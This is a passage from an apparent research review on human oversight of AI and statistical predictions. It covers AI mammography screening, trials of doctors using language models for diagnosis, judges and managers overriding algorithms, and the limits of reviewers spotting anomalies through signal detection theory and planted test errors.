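Overall, screening with the system found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, and led to slightly fewer recalls. These figures are less reliable than MASAI's because PRAIM was not a randomised trial. The radiologists chose whether to use the software for each mammogram, and some opened it mainly for those it had already labelled normal. The researchers, some of whom work for Vara, the company that makes the software, adjusted for this statistically. Much of the increase was in cancers that had not yet become invasive, some of which might never have needed treatment.

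The system labelled 154,891 mammograms in the AI group as normal, but radiologists still sent 8,032 of them to a consensus conference. They recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if no radiologist had looked at the mammograms labelled normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower, instead of 2.5%.

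On those figures, human review of the system's confident all-clears added very little. But the radiologists could see the label before they started, and they spent a median of 16 seconds on these mammograms, about half as long as on those with no label. They found the 20 cancers at that speed, and might have found others with more careful reading.

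## Diagnosis by language models: doctors who score below the model alone

Diagnosing a new patient is more open-ended than reading a mammogram, where a radiologist answers one question about one image. The doctor starts with a complaint, such as stomach pain, that many diseases could explain, and has to think of the right disease before judging how likely it is. Language models do this well when they receive the facts in writing, and a 2024 trial started a debate about what doctors add.

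In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. For each case, they named up to three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed next steps. The graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

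The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same cases themselves, its median score was 92%. The doctors who had access to GPT-4 did use it, according to every surviving chat log.

The 92% comes from a secondary analysis of only three runs through six cases, and it is a score for written reasoning, not the share of patients diagnosed correctly. On the final diagnosis alone, the odds of a better answer were 1.4 times as high for doctors with GPT-4 as for doctors without it. The uncertainty range was 0.7 to 2.8, so the trial was too small to show whether GPT-4 improved their final diagnoses.

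Goh and colleagues suggest several reasons why the doctors gained so little. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts, while the doctors wrote their own, so training them to instruct the model might help. Hospitals could also build tested instructions into their software. The chatbot might also be more useful if it pointed out findings that did not fit the doctor's diagnosis. The trial tested none of these ideas. The 2026 review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* points out that the trial also did not show that the doctors were overconfident.

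The result may also depend on the task. The same review describes another trial, in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Using GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case.

### Putting both opinions side by side

Some of the same researchers then changed the procedure in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), in which 70 doctors worked on the same six cases with a customised version of GPT-4. A member of the research team first showed the doctors how to paste the whole case into the chat, so the result no longer depended on how well each doctor could phrase a question. The researchers instructed the model to list its own diagnoses, set out where they agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticise both lists.

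In one version of the procedure, doctors saw the model's opinion before giving their own. In the other, they first answered using ordinary resources, then pasted their answers and the case into the chat.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% |
| Doctor first, then model | 82% |
| Model first, then doctor | 85% |
| Model alone | 90% |

The 75% is what the doctors in the second version scored before they consulted the model, not the score of a separate control group. Some of their improvement to 82% may therefore have come from looking at the case again. These doctors also had more experience with AI than those in the 2024 trial. For both reasons, the two trials together do not prove that the side-by-side comparison caused the gain.

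When doctors changed their answers after consulting the model, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. But this part is worth only 4 of the 19 points. The rest are for listing plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them, where a model that writes everything out has an advantage over a doctor who is short of time.

The doctors still did not outperform the model, probably in part because everything they knew about the patient was in the text they had pasted into the chat. They could add only medical knowledge or judgment that the model lacked, and they had to recognise when they were right.

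In the doctor-first version, the model's opinion was also less independent than the researchers intended, even though they had instructed it to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them, but 3% of the time in the version where it went first. A model that repeats a doctor's mistaken diagnosis gives her a reason to keep it. Showing the model's opinion first avoids this, but the doctor may then anchor on the model's answer.

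The gap between the doctors and the model may also be smaller than it looks. Everett and colleagues scored only 30 of the model's answers, and their paper gives the model's average as 90% in one place and 87% in another. The difference between the model and either group of doctors was not statistically significant, so although the doctors did not beat the model, the trial does not show that they did worse.

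### Right answers that doctors turned down

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual answers from 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, who each worked on up to ten difficult cases. Those in the AI group gave their diagnoses, saw a suggestion that GPT-5 had produced in advance, and could then revise their answers.

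Doctors without AI included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 37.2% of cases, compared with 57.5% for doctors with AI. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. Before seeing the AI's suggestions, the doctors in the AI group had scored 25.4%, well below the group without AI. They may have tried less hard because they knew they would get help, or the difference may be due to chance.

In 178 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The doctors corrected their answer in 85 of these cases and stayed wrong in the other 93. If they had been reviewing GPT-5's diagnoses for approval, sticking to their own answer in those 93 cases would have been a false override.

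They made the opposite mistake only once, changing one of 69 initially right answers to a wrong one after seeing a wrong suggestion. It is unclear how many of GPT-5's suggestions for those 69 answers were wrong, so this does not show how often doctors follow bad advice. Other studies suggest that they do so more often. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled doctors despite their training in AI. The radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues also often adopted GPT-4's wrong diagnoses.

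A doctor who mostly trusts her own first idea will reject good and bad suggestions alike. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a 2026 interview study of German general practice trainees, one trainee described using models to look for diagnoses they had missed: "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." This policy makes sense for a doctor who is usually right, but it leads to avoidable errors when the doctor is right a quarter of the time and the model is right three-quarters of the time.

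Training might help doctors accept more of the right suggestions. Bentegeac and colleagues describe a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors took a course in AI before the test. Those who used a model scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those who did not. But this comparison measures the effect of using the model after the course, so it doesn't show whether the course helped.

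### Approving a plan the model has drafted

In all these trials, the doctors wrote the final answer themselves. Google researchers tested something closer to sign-off in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Their system, AMIE, interviews patients by text chat. The researchers instructed it not to give medical advice during the chat, because regulations reserve individual diagnosis and treatment for licensed professionals (a later section covers the rules on autonomous medical devices). A second program checked each message for advice before the patient saw it.

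After the interview, AMIE wrote a clinical note with its diagnoses and a treatment plan, and drafted a message to the patient. A doctor later reviewed these alongside the full transcript. She could edit any part of the note or message, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same rules. The reviewing doctors had a median of 12 years' experience and did not know who had conducted each interview. Other doctors then rated the notes before and after editing.

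AMIE's top diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career doctors and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The reviewers approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. Reviewing took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

The reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in 4 scenarios and worsened them in 13. Their edits to the early-career doctors' notes improved the diagnoses in 12 scenarios. The reviewers believed that about 40% of the sections they reviewed, across all three groups, needed clinically important changes. The independent raters disagreed with many of these changes, and judged that the reviewers had not edited the message to the patient appropriately in 26 of the 60 AMIE scenarios.

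By this measure, the review of AMIE's diagnoses was nominal, although the doctors worked hard at it. Some of the contrast may be regression to the mean, the same effect that made weaker radiologists seem to gain more from predictions. The reviewers were also more experienced than the doctors AMIE outscored, and the study did not test them working alone, so it cannot show whether AMIE outperformed them.

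The reviewers' edits did improve the recommendations for follow-up, although they made the choice of tests worse. In interviews and a review of the edits, Vedadi and colleagues found that the reviewers consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up or got wrong. In one note, AMIE had missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The reviewers also often added advice to seek more urgent care, which all three groups tended to leave out. A missed emergency can do far more harm than a slightly worse list of diagnoses, so these edits could justify the review even if average quality did not rise. The study did not measure harm, so it cannot show whether they did.

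Google funded the study and employed all its authors. They argue that the reviewers might have done better if they had been trained and given a clearer idea of the clinic they were supposed to be working in. Some edits were meant to help with billing or to inform other doctors, and the raters may not have valued them.

### What a written case leaves out

The main objection to the trials that used written cases is that someone has already done much of the doctor's work. In an ordinary consultation, a doctor has to ask questions, examine the patient and choose tests. A written case already contains the findings, usually without the irrelevant details. For this reason, Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as support for letting models diagnose without a doctor.

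The AMIE study partly addresses this objection. Examiners listed ten warning signs to ask about in each scenario, and AMIE covered 64% of them, more than either human group. But the patients were actors following scripts, and nobody could physically examine them. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a review by Chen and colleagues in which language models outperformed people in only 33% of direct comparisons. The models outperformed people less often when the task was more realistic or the clinicians were more experienced. Many of those comparisons probably used older models.

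In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 real patients at a Boston clinic chatted with a newer version of AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched every chat and never had to stop one. The doctor who then saw the patient received the transcript and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, but not its treatment plan.

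Eight weeks later, researchers used the medical records of the 98 patients who had attended their appointments to determine their diagnoses. AMIE's first choice was right for 56% of them, and its list of up to seven diagnoses included the correct one for 90%. Raters who did not know the source judged AMIE's and the doctors' diagnoses about equally good. They also found no significant difference in how safe or appropriate the treatment plans were, but rated the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

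AMIE's large lead in the simulated consultations therefore did not appear in live care. The doctors had information that AMIE lacked, since they could examine the patient, read the medical records and consider what the clinic could actually do. The Boston study did not measure how much this information contributed (a later section discusses it as a reason to override a system). Many of the doctors had also read AMIE's list before making their own diagnosis, which would make the two more alike. No test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so AMIE was often judged against the opinion of a doctor who may have seen its suggestions. The patients were also easier to assess than many, since the study excluded emergencies, pregnancy, mental health problems and anyone with more than one main complaint.

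The doctors who approved AMIE's drafts in the simulated study read the same transcript AMIE had worked from and could not question the patient themselves. In interviews afterwards, they asked for ways to call the patient or order tests before deciding. Doing so would use some of the time the arrangement saves, but it would give them information AMIE did not have.

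## Judges and managers who override statistical predictions

An old argument for letting people overrule a statistical prediction is that they may have private information, such as what a doctor learns by phoning the patient. Judges, managers and sales planners have worked with such predictions for years, and researchers have checked how the overrides turned out.

### The broken leg

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the facts of a case in her head, while in statistical prediction, a formula combines them in a fixed way. Meehl found about 20 studies that tested both, on outcomes such as success in training and breaking parole. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the person.

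Later evidence mostly favored formulas over human judgment. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies from psychology and medicine and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than people on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and people did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Experienced people still did worse than the formulas, and people did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person they were assessing.

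These comparisons mostly test people against formulas, so they don't show whether a person could improve a formula's predictions by correcting a few of them. Meehl described a case in which a person clearly could. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula does not include broken legs because they are too rare, so the observer should ignore it and predict that the man will stay at home.

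The example is convincing because the broken leg is certain and almost decides the outcome. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 such predictions and gets 900 right, and 5 of its errors involve a broken leg. An observer who overrides only those 5 raises accuracy from 90% to 90.5%. She then starts overriding whenever the man looks tired, which happens in another 100 cases. Tiredness matters, since the formula is right in only 70 of these cases instead of the usual 90. But by overriding all 100, she corrects 30 errors and reverses 70 correct predictions, so accuracy falls to 86.5%.

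If all mistakes are equally bad, an override is justified only when some fact makes the formula more likely to be wrong than right, not just less reliable than usual. Such facts are rare, but almost every case has some detail that the formula leaves out, so anyone who wants to disagree with it can point to something that seems to justify an override.

### Outcomes that a decision hides

People who override statistical predictions too often may never find out that they do. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail until trial doesn't learn whether he would have come to court if released. Researchers call this the *selective-labels problem*, because the decision in each case determines whether they can see the outcome.

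Suppose a formula recommends releasing 100 defendants. The judge releases 80, of whom 8 commit an offence, and detains the other 20. If she had followed the formula, the number of offenders could have been anywhere from 8 to 28. Her record would look the same whether all 20 of the people she detained were dangerous or all were harmless.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared bail judges in a large American city. Between 2016 and 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases with the help of a points score based on age, criminal record and current charges. The score recommended detaining about 16% of defendants, but judges released 54% of them anyway. Judges also overrode 12% of its recommendations to release.

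The shift rota determined which judge each defendant got, so the judges saw similar groups of people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and their records show how such people behave when free. Angelova and colleagues used the trend across all judges to estimate what would happen if everyone below that score went free. They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look less skilled merely for being more lenient.

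At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct (missing a court date or getting arrested again) than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than someone choosing defendants at random, though the 69% figure is quite uncertain. Among the people the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. If the judges had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%, although total offences would have been higher because more people would have been free.

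The estimates rely heavily on the trend across judges. Without that trend or any assumptions about how the detained defendants would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious estimate, which extends the trend only as far as the most lenient judge, is that at least 87% did worse.

Employers face a similar problem, because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The main measure of success was how long new workers stayed, since the median worker left after 99 days and the firms had to pay for several weeks of training.

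After the test was introduced, new hires stayed in the job about 25% longer because of it. Hoffman and colleagues studied 445 managers and counted an exception whenever one hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one was not hired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. At the same location and with similar applicants, managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time.

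The researchers looked at applicants whom managers had turned down but who got a job at the same place in a later month. Green applicants in this group stayed 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them and 4% longer than the yellows, though the 4% difference could be due to chance. Applicants who were still available months later may not represent everyone the managers passed over.

The data also did not show who had turned down a job, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant only because the greens had refused would appear to have made an exception. This explanation is less likely because the result held when the researchers kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs. The comparison still doesn't show that every exception was a mistake, because managers who made few exceptions may have saved them for cases where they knew something decisive that the prediction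 left out.

### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of the bail judges outperformed the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were too uncertain to identify which ones, so Angelova and colleagues compared the judges most likely to have done worse than the algorithm with the rest. The first group raised misconduct by 3.5 points compared with the algorithm, and the rest lowered it by 1.5 points. Luck does not fully explain the gap, since judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half.

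The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants with similar scores and records. Years of experience, a law degree and work as a prosecutor made no detectable difference to a judge's chance of being in the better group, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it.

The weaker and better judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm ignored. Judges usually decided before the hearing, from a report that included such details as the defendant's address and warnings from a pretrial officer. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people whose reports contained warnings that did predict misconduct.

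The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial in another case, their release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower for their next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed. Across all the judges, misconduct did not fall noticeably after these events, so the extra caution seems to have achieved little.

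In a survey that only 28 judges answered, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and the weaker ones gave more weight to race. *Man and machine*, a 2026 review of AI in the courts, cautions that even the full sample of 62 judges is small, so this account of how the better judges differed is suggestive at best.

### Products and sales forecasts

An experiment can avoid the selective-labels problem by comparing outcomes when people may override a system with outcomes when they may not. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports one at a company that sells car parts, where merchants could overrule a tool that used data to make product decisions. Overall, their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

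But the overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, and the losses came from mature and declining products. A likely reason is that a new product's sales history is too short for the tool to learn much from, while a merchant may know which cars are about to need the part. For an established product, the sales history probably already reflects most of what the merchant knows.

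Sales forecasts are easier to judge, since the company eventually sees what it sold whatever the forecast was, although if a low forecast leaves a shop short of stock, its sales will understate what customers wanted. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, studied more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies. Software produced each initial forecast, and planners could then adjust it, supposedly to allow for exceptional circumstances such as a promotion.

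Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. A planner who doubles a forecast usually has a specific reason, such as a half-price offer next month, but one who raises it by 3% may only feel that the number looks low. Fildes and colleagues also found that upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

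Planners also adjust forecasts for reasons that have little to do with new information. Fildes and Goodwin give the example of planners reacting to a large error in the previous forecast. In an earlier article, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), they asked whether accuracy would suffer if planners made half as many adjustments.

### Which private information is worth acting on

In these studies, helpful overrides mostly seem to be based on specific facts the system lacked, such as a defendant's drug problem or a planned promotion. Harmful ones often seem to be based on a general impression, such as a good interview, alarm about another case or hope for higher sales. The child-welfare caseworkers who saw miscalculated risk scores also had separate information about each family. But the researchers rarely observed the reason for an individual override, so they did not test this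 pattern directly.

A specific fact about a case justifies overriding a statistical prediction only if it is closely connected to the outcome, and people are often wrong about the connection. Everyone knows that a broken leg is likely to keep someone from going out for the evening. A missing telephone number is just as specific, but judges who relied on it did worse. A judge can learn whether it predicts misconduct only by following many such defendants, and she rarely hears what happened to them. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on the people they released who went on to commit misconduct.

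They also suggest giving the algorithm the facts that the better judges use. That would probably improve its recommendations, but it would also remove some of the judges' reasons to override it. If a fact comes up often enough for people to learn its effect, it comes up often enough for software to learn it too. The judges' remaining private information would then be mainly facts that are rare or hard to record.

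The better judges overrode the algorithm as often as their colleagues did, which is also a problem for the view that good overrides must be rare. But the algorithm can recommend detaining someone without predicting that he will probably offend. By the study's figures, only about 29% of the people released against such a recommendation missed court or were arrested again. The score ranks defendants by risk, and modest evidence can change someone's rank. Meehl's formula put the probability of a cinema visit at 90%, so the observer needed much stronger evidence to overrule it.

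In three of the four forecasting companies, planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average, even though they made so many. The forecasting methods were typically simple, according to *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier working paper by the same team. A method that uses only past sales can't account for next month's promotion. People can add less to a better system, as the break-even condition implies. When the bail researchers replaced the points score with a machine-learning model that used the same facts, the share of judges who did worse rose from 90% to 95%.

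Broad judgment can also be useful when the system has not seen the main evidence. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study of scientific grant proposals in which reviewers picked up signs of quality that CVs and other measures had missed. The reviewers' opinions were general impressions, but they came from reading the proposals, which the measures did not cover. The hiring managers also had their own information from interviews, but they did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn which impressions were reliable.

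Finally, some overrides require no private information. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention unsupervised pricing programs that offered one textbook for $23 million and thousands of other products for a penny each. Anyone who had looked at those prices could have stopped them. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) treats errors in the data and unusual facts about a case as grounds for letting a judge override a recommendation.

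### Aims the prediction leaves out

Defenders of judges and managers reply that these studies may measure the wrong outcomes, and that an override that looks like a bad prediction could be a sensible choice. A manager might accept that a worker will quit early because she expects him to work faster, and a judge might care about more than the risk of another arrest.

The hiring and bail studies both tested this reply. Hoffman and colleagues had data on hourly output for about a quarter of the workers. They found no evidence that managers who made more exceptions hired faster workers, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small gain.

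In the bail study, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so other aims were not a legitimate reason to depart from the algorithm. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before. The judges' worse results are therefore unlikely to come from worrying more about violence than about missed court dates. The judges who predicted better also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so the weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

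The bail comparison holds each judge's release rate fixed, so it leaves out the important choice of how many people to release and can't show whether the algorithm detains too many. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which analyses preliminary data from the first randomised trial of giving judges a pretrial risk score, suggests that the score's recommendations may be harsher than necessary. A judge who predicts no better than the score could still be right to release more people than it recommends.

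The reply is much stronger for sentencing, where judges may legitimately pursue several aims. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that a risk score in Virginia would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it. Young people are more likely to reoffend, but many courts regard youth as a reason for leniency. The judges systematically departed from the score's recommendations, which prevented some of this harm but also lost some of the score's potential benefits. When the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in sentencing, they relied on judges' freedom to decide how much weight to give the scores, as Green describes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*.

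The same freedom lets judges pursue aims that few people would defend. In Kentucky, judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was Black than when a similar defendant was white, and racial gaps in release widened. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little.

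Judges may also want to protect themselves from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. She argues that the recommendation may change the consequences of a decision for the judge, who can presumably point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime.

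A judge who departs from a score to serve another aim does not need to predict better than the score, but she must be able to say what the aim is. If the aim applies to a whole group, such as young offenders, lawmakers could also build it into the recommendation, so that a defendant's outcome would depend less on which judge hears the case. That would be harder for a reason that arises in only one case, such as a defendant being the only person able to care for a dying parent.

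## Spotting anomalies: the task left to an outclassed reviewer

The doctors, arbitrators and judges in the last few sections usually formed their own view of a case and weighed it against the system's. A reviewer who is worse than the system tends to lose accuracy that way. The proposal to limit her to anomaly spotting would have her look only for signs that something is abnormal, without deciding each case again. For example, a hospital porter who can't interpret a heart trace can still see that the cable has come loose.

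### What it takes to see that something is wrong

Some anomalies are obvious to anyone who looks, but spotting others requires knowledge of the field or the software. The table sorts them for an imaginary hospital program that recommends doses of medicine.

| Sign | Example | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt or missing input | The record gives the patient's weight as 0 kg | A look at the input |
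| Outputs that contradict each other | The dose changes when a nurse enters the same weight in pounds | Two outputs to compare |
| Consequences out of proportion | The program stops every medicine on a ward | A sense of what normally happens |
| Breach of a known constraint | The dose is above the permitted maximum | The rule |
| A case unlike those the system was built for | The patient is a premature baby, and the program learned from adults | Knowledge of how developers built the program |

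Some signs of error appear only across many outputs. Gaube and colleagues list an unexpected distribution of outputs as one of the cues an overseer can use. If the program usually recommends the lowest dose for a third of patients but recommends it for two-thirds one week, something has probably gone wrong, even if each prescription looks normal.

Software can do much of this work. Anyone who can state a rule exactly, such as a maximum dose, can program a computer to enforce it without lapses in attention. Bainbridge's argument about the original decision also applies to checking it. The person is left mainly with anomalies that nobody thought to write a rule for. Before a pricing program offered a textbook for $23 million, for example, a bookseller might not have thought to set a maximum price.

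### Errors that leave no sign

Suppose the right dose for a patient is 60 mg and the program recommends 40 mg. The record is complete, the patient is typical and both doses are common. A reviewer looking for anomalies will approve the wrong dose because it is plausible. Only someone who could work out the dose more accurately than the program, or who had information about the patient that the program lacked, would have a reason to object.

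Anomaly spotting cannot catch errors that, like this one, look normal. If 7 of a program's 10 errors look normal, even a perfect spotter catches only 3. The share of such errors probably grows as a system improves, because developers find and fix the conspicuous ones first. It may also grow if training favours errors that look right to people, which a later section discusses.

Strange outputs can also be correct. The bishop move that Jon Edwards prepared for correspondence chess at first seemed to lose a piece, but it won the game. A club player reviewing an engine's moves would have flagged it, along with the engine's real blunders. If a system is better than its reviewer, some of its best outputs will surprise her, so surprise alone is weak evidence of an error. A weight of 0 kg is much better evidence, because no amount of skill could explain it.

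### How many false flags it takes to catch an error

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to analyse how reviewers spot errors. The theory separates two factors that a reviewer's catch rate combines: *sensitivity*, which is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and *response bias*, which is how readily she reports an error, given the evidence she has.

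In the simplest version, each output arouses some level of suspicion in the reviewer, and she flags it if the level is above her threshold, *t*. Suspicion varies from one output to the next, but wrong outputs arouse more of it on average. The gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d-prime") and represents her sensitivity. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

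share of errors flagged = Φ(*d′* − *t*)

share of right outputs flagged = Φ(−*t*)

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 10 of them wrong, and the reviewer has a fairly good *d′* of 2. Given one correct output and one wrong one side by side, she would find the wrong one more suspicious 92% of the time. To catch 8 of the 10 errors, she must set her threshold low enough that she also flags about 12% of the correct outputs, or about 122. If she raises the threshold to cut these false flags to about 5, she catches only about 3 errors.

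Whether either threshold is useful depends on what happens after a flag. The table compares two arrangements. In one, every flag replaces the output with its opposite, as when a decision can only be yes or no. In the other, someone reviews each flagged output again and always reaches the right answer.

| Threshold | Errors caught (of 10) | False flags (of 990) | Accuracy if every flag is an override | Accuracy after a perfect second look |
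|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 8 | 122 | 87.6% | 99.8% |
| 2.57 | 3 | 5 | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| 3.30 | 1 | 0.5 | 99.05% | 99.1% |

The system alone is right 99% of the time, so at the first two thresholds the overrides do more harm than good. If every flag is an override, the third threshold is the best she can choose, and it improves the results by only about one output in 2,000. If each flag prompts a second look instead, the same reviewer can be very useful, because she reduces the number of outputs that need checking from 1,000 to 130, and those 130 include 8 of the 10 errors.

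The second look must be quick, because most of the flagged outputs are already right. At ten minutes each, checking all 130 takes about 22 hours. The second look must also be accurate. Someone who judges 90% of the flagged outputs correctly will fix about 7 errors but spoil about 12 right outputs. They would need to judge about 94% correctly to avoid spoiling more outputs than they fix.

As the system improves, the reviewer raises more false flags for each error she catches. At the most lenient threshold, she would raise over 150 per error caught if the system made only one error in 1,000 outputs. Increasing her sensitivity would help much more than changing the threshold. With a *d′* of 3 instead of 2, she could catch 8 of the original 10 errors while raising about 15 false flags. An organisation can therefore gain a lot by telling reviewers to look for specific signs that rarely appear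 in correct outputs, instead of asking them to flag anything that feels wrong.

Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors. A reviewer can't look for unfair outputs until someone chooses a standard of fairness, and a system may treat two groups differently without any single decision looking unfair.

### Why people miss rare errors

An organisation can ask a reviewer to flag freely, but she tends to need stronger evidence before flagging when she seldom finds anything. The best-known demonstration is *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Wolfe and colleagues. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that, in their simulated baggage-screening task, the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

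Later experiments have repeatedly found this *rare-target effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one (*g* = −1.80), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices.

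The size of the effect is uncertain. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some weaker results went unpublished. More than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed to include them. Most of the experiments also used targets in typically 2% to 5% of cases, which is more often than they occur in many real jobs. Breast screening in North America finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

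A higher threshold can be sensible when errors are rare, because a given level of suspicion is then more likely to be a false alarm. A reviewer whose every flag overrides the system should set a very high threshold. But when a flag only leads to a quick second look, a higher threshold is harmful, because she misses errors to avoid false alarms that would have mattered little.

Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every case whether they were right made the effect stronger. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. This is a problem for training reviewers, because Berger and colleagues argued from the experiments they reviewed that feedback may also teach people when to trust a system.

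A change in threshold may not fully explain the misses. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of them to lapses of attention, which is closer to Bainbridge's account of an operator watching a quiet display.

### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

Airports use *threat image projection* to add a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots the fake threat immediately learns that it was a test. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), many countries require such a system, and airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats. The images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective.

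*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In the study, 102 students searched for a letter T among L-shapes, with a T in only 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, raised the share of real Ts that the students found. The share rose whether the added displays came in one batch or were scattered through the task, and false alarms stayed rare.

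The benefit was limited to the kind of target planted, though. In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often but did not examine more of each display, which may explain the limited benefit.

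Other studies have been less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback were the only remedy that worked, and they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

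An organisation could plant errors among a system's outputs in the same way, but only the kinds it knows about, such as a missing patient weight or a prescription for ten times the maximum dose. If the T-and-O result carries over, this will help a reviewer find those errors but won't make her better at finding unfamiliar ones. When the system is more capable than everyone in the organisation, nobody there may know what its remaining errors look like.

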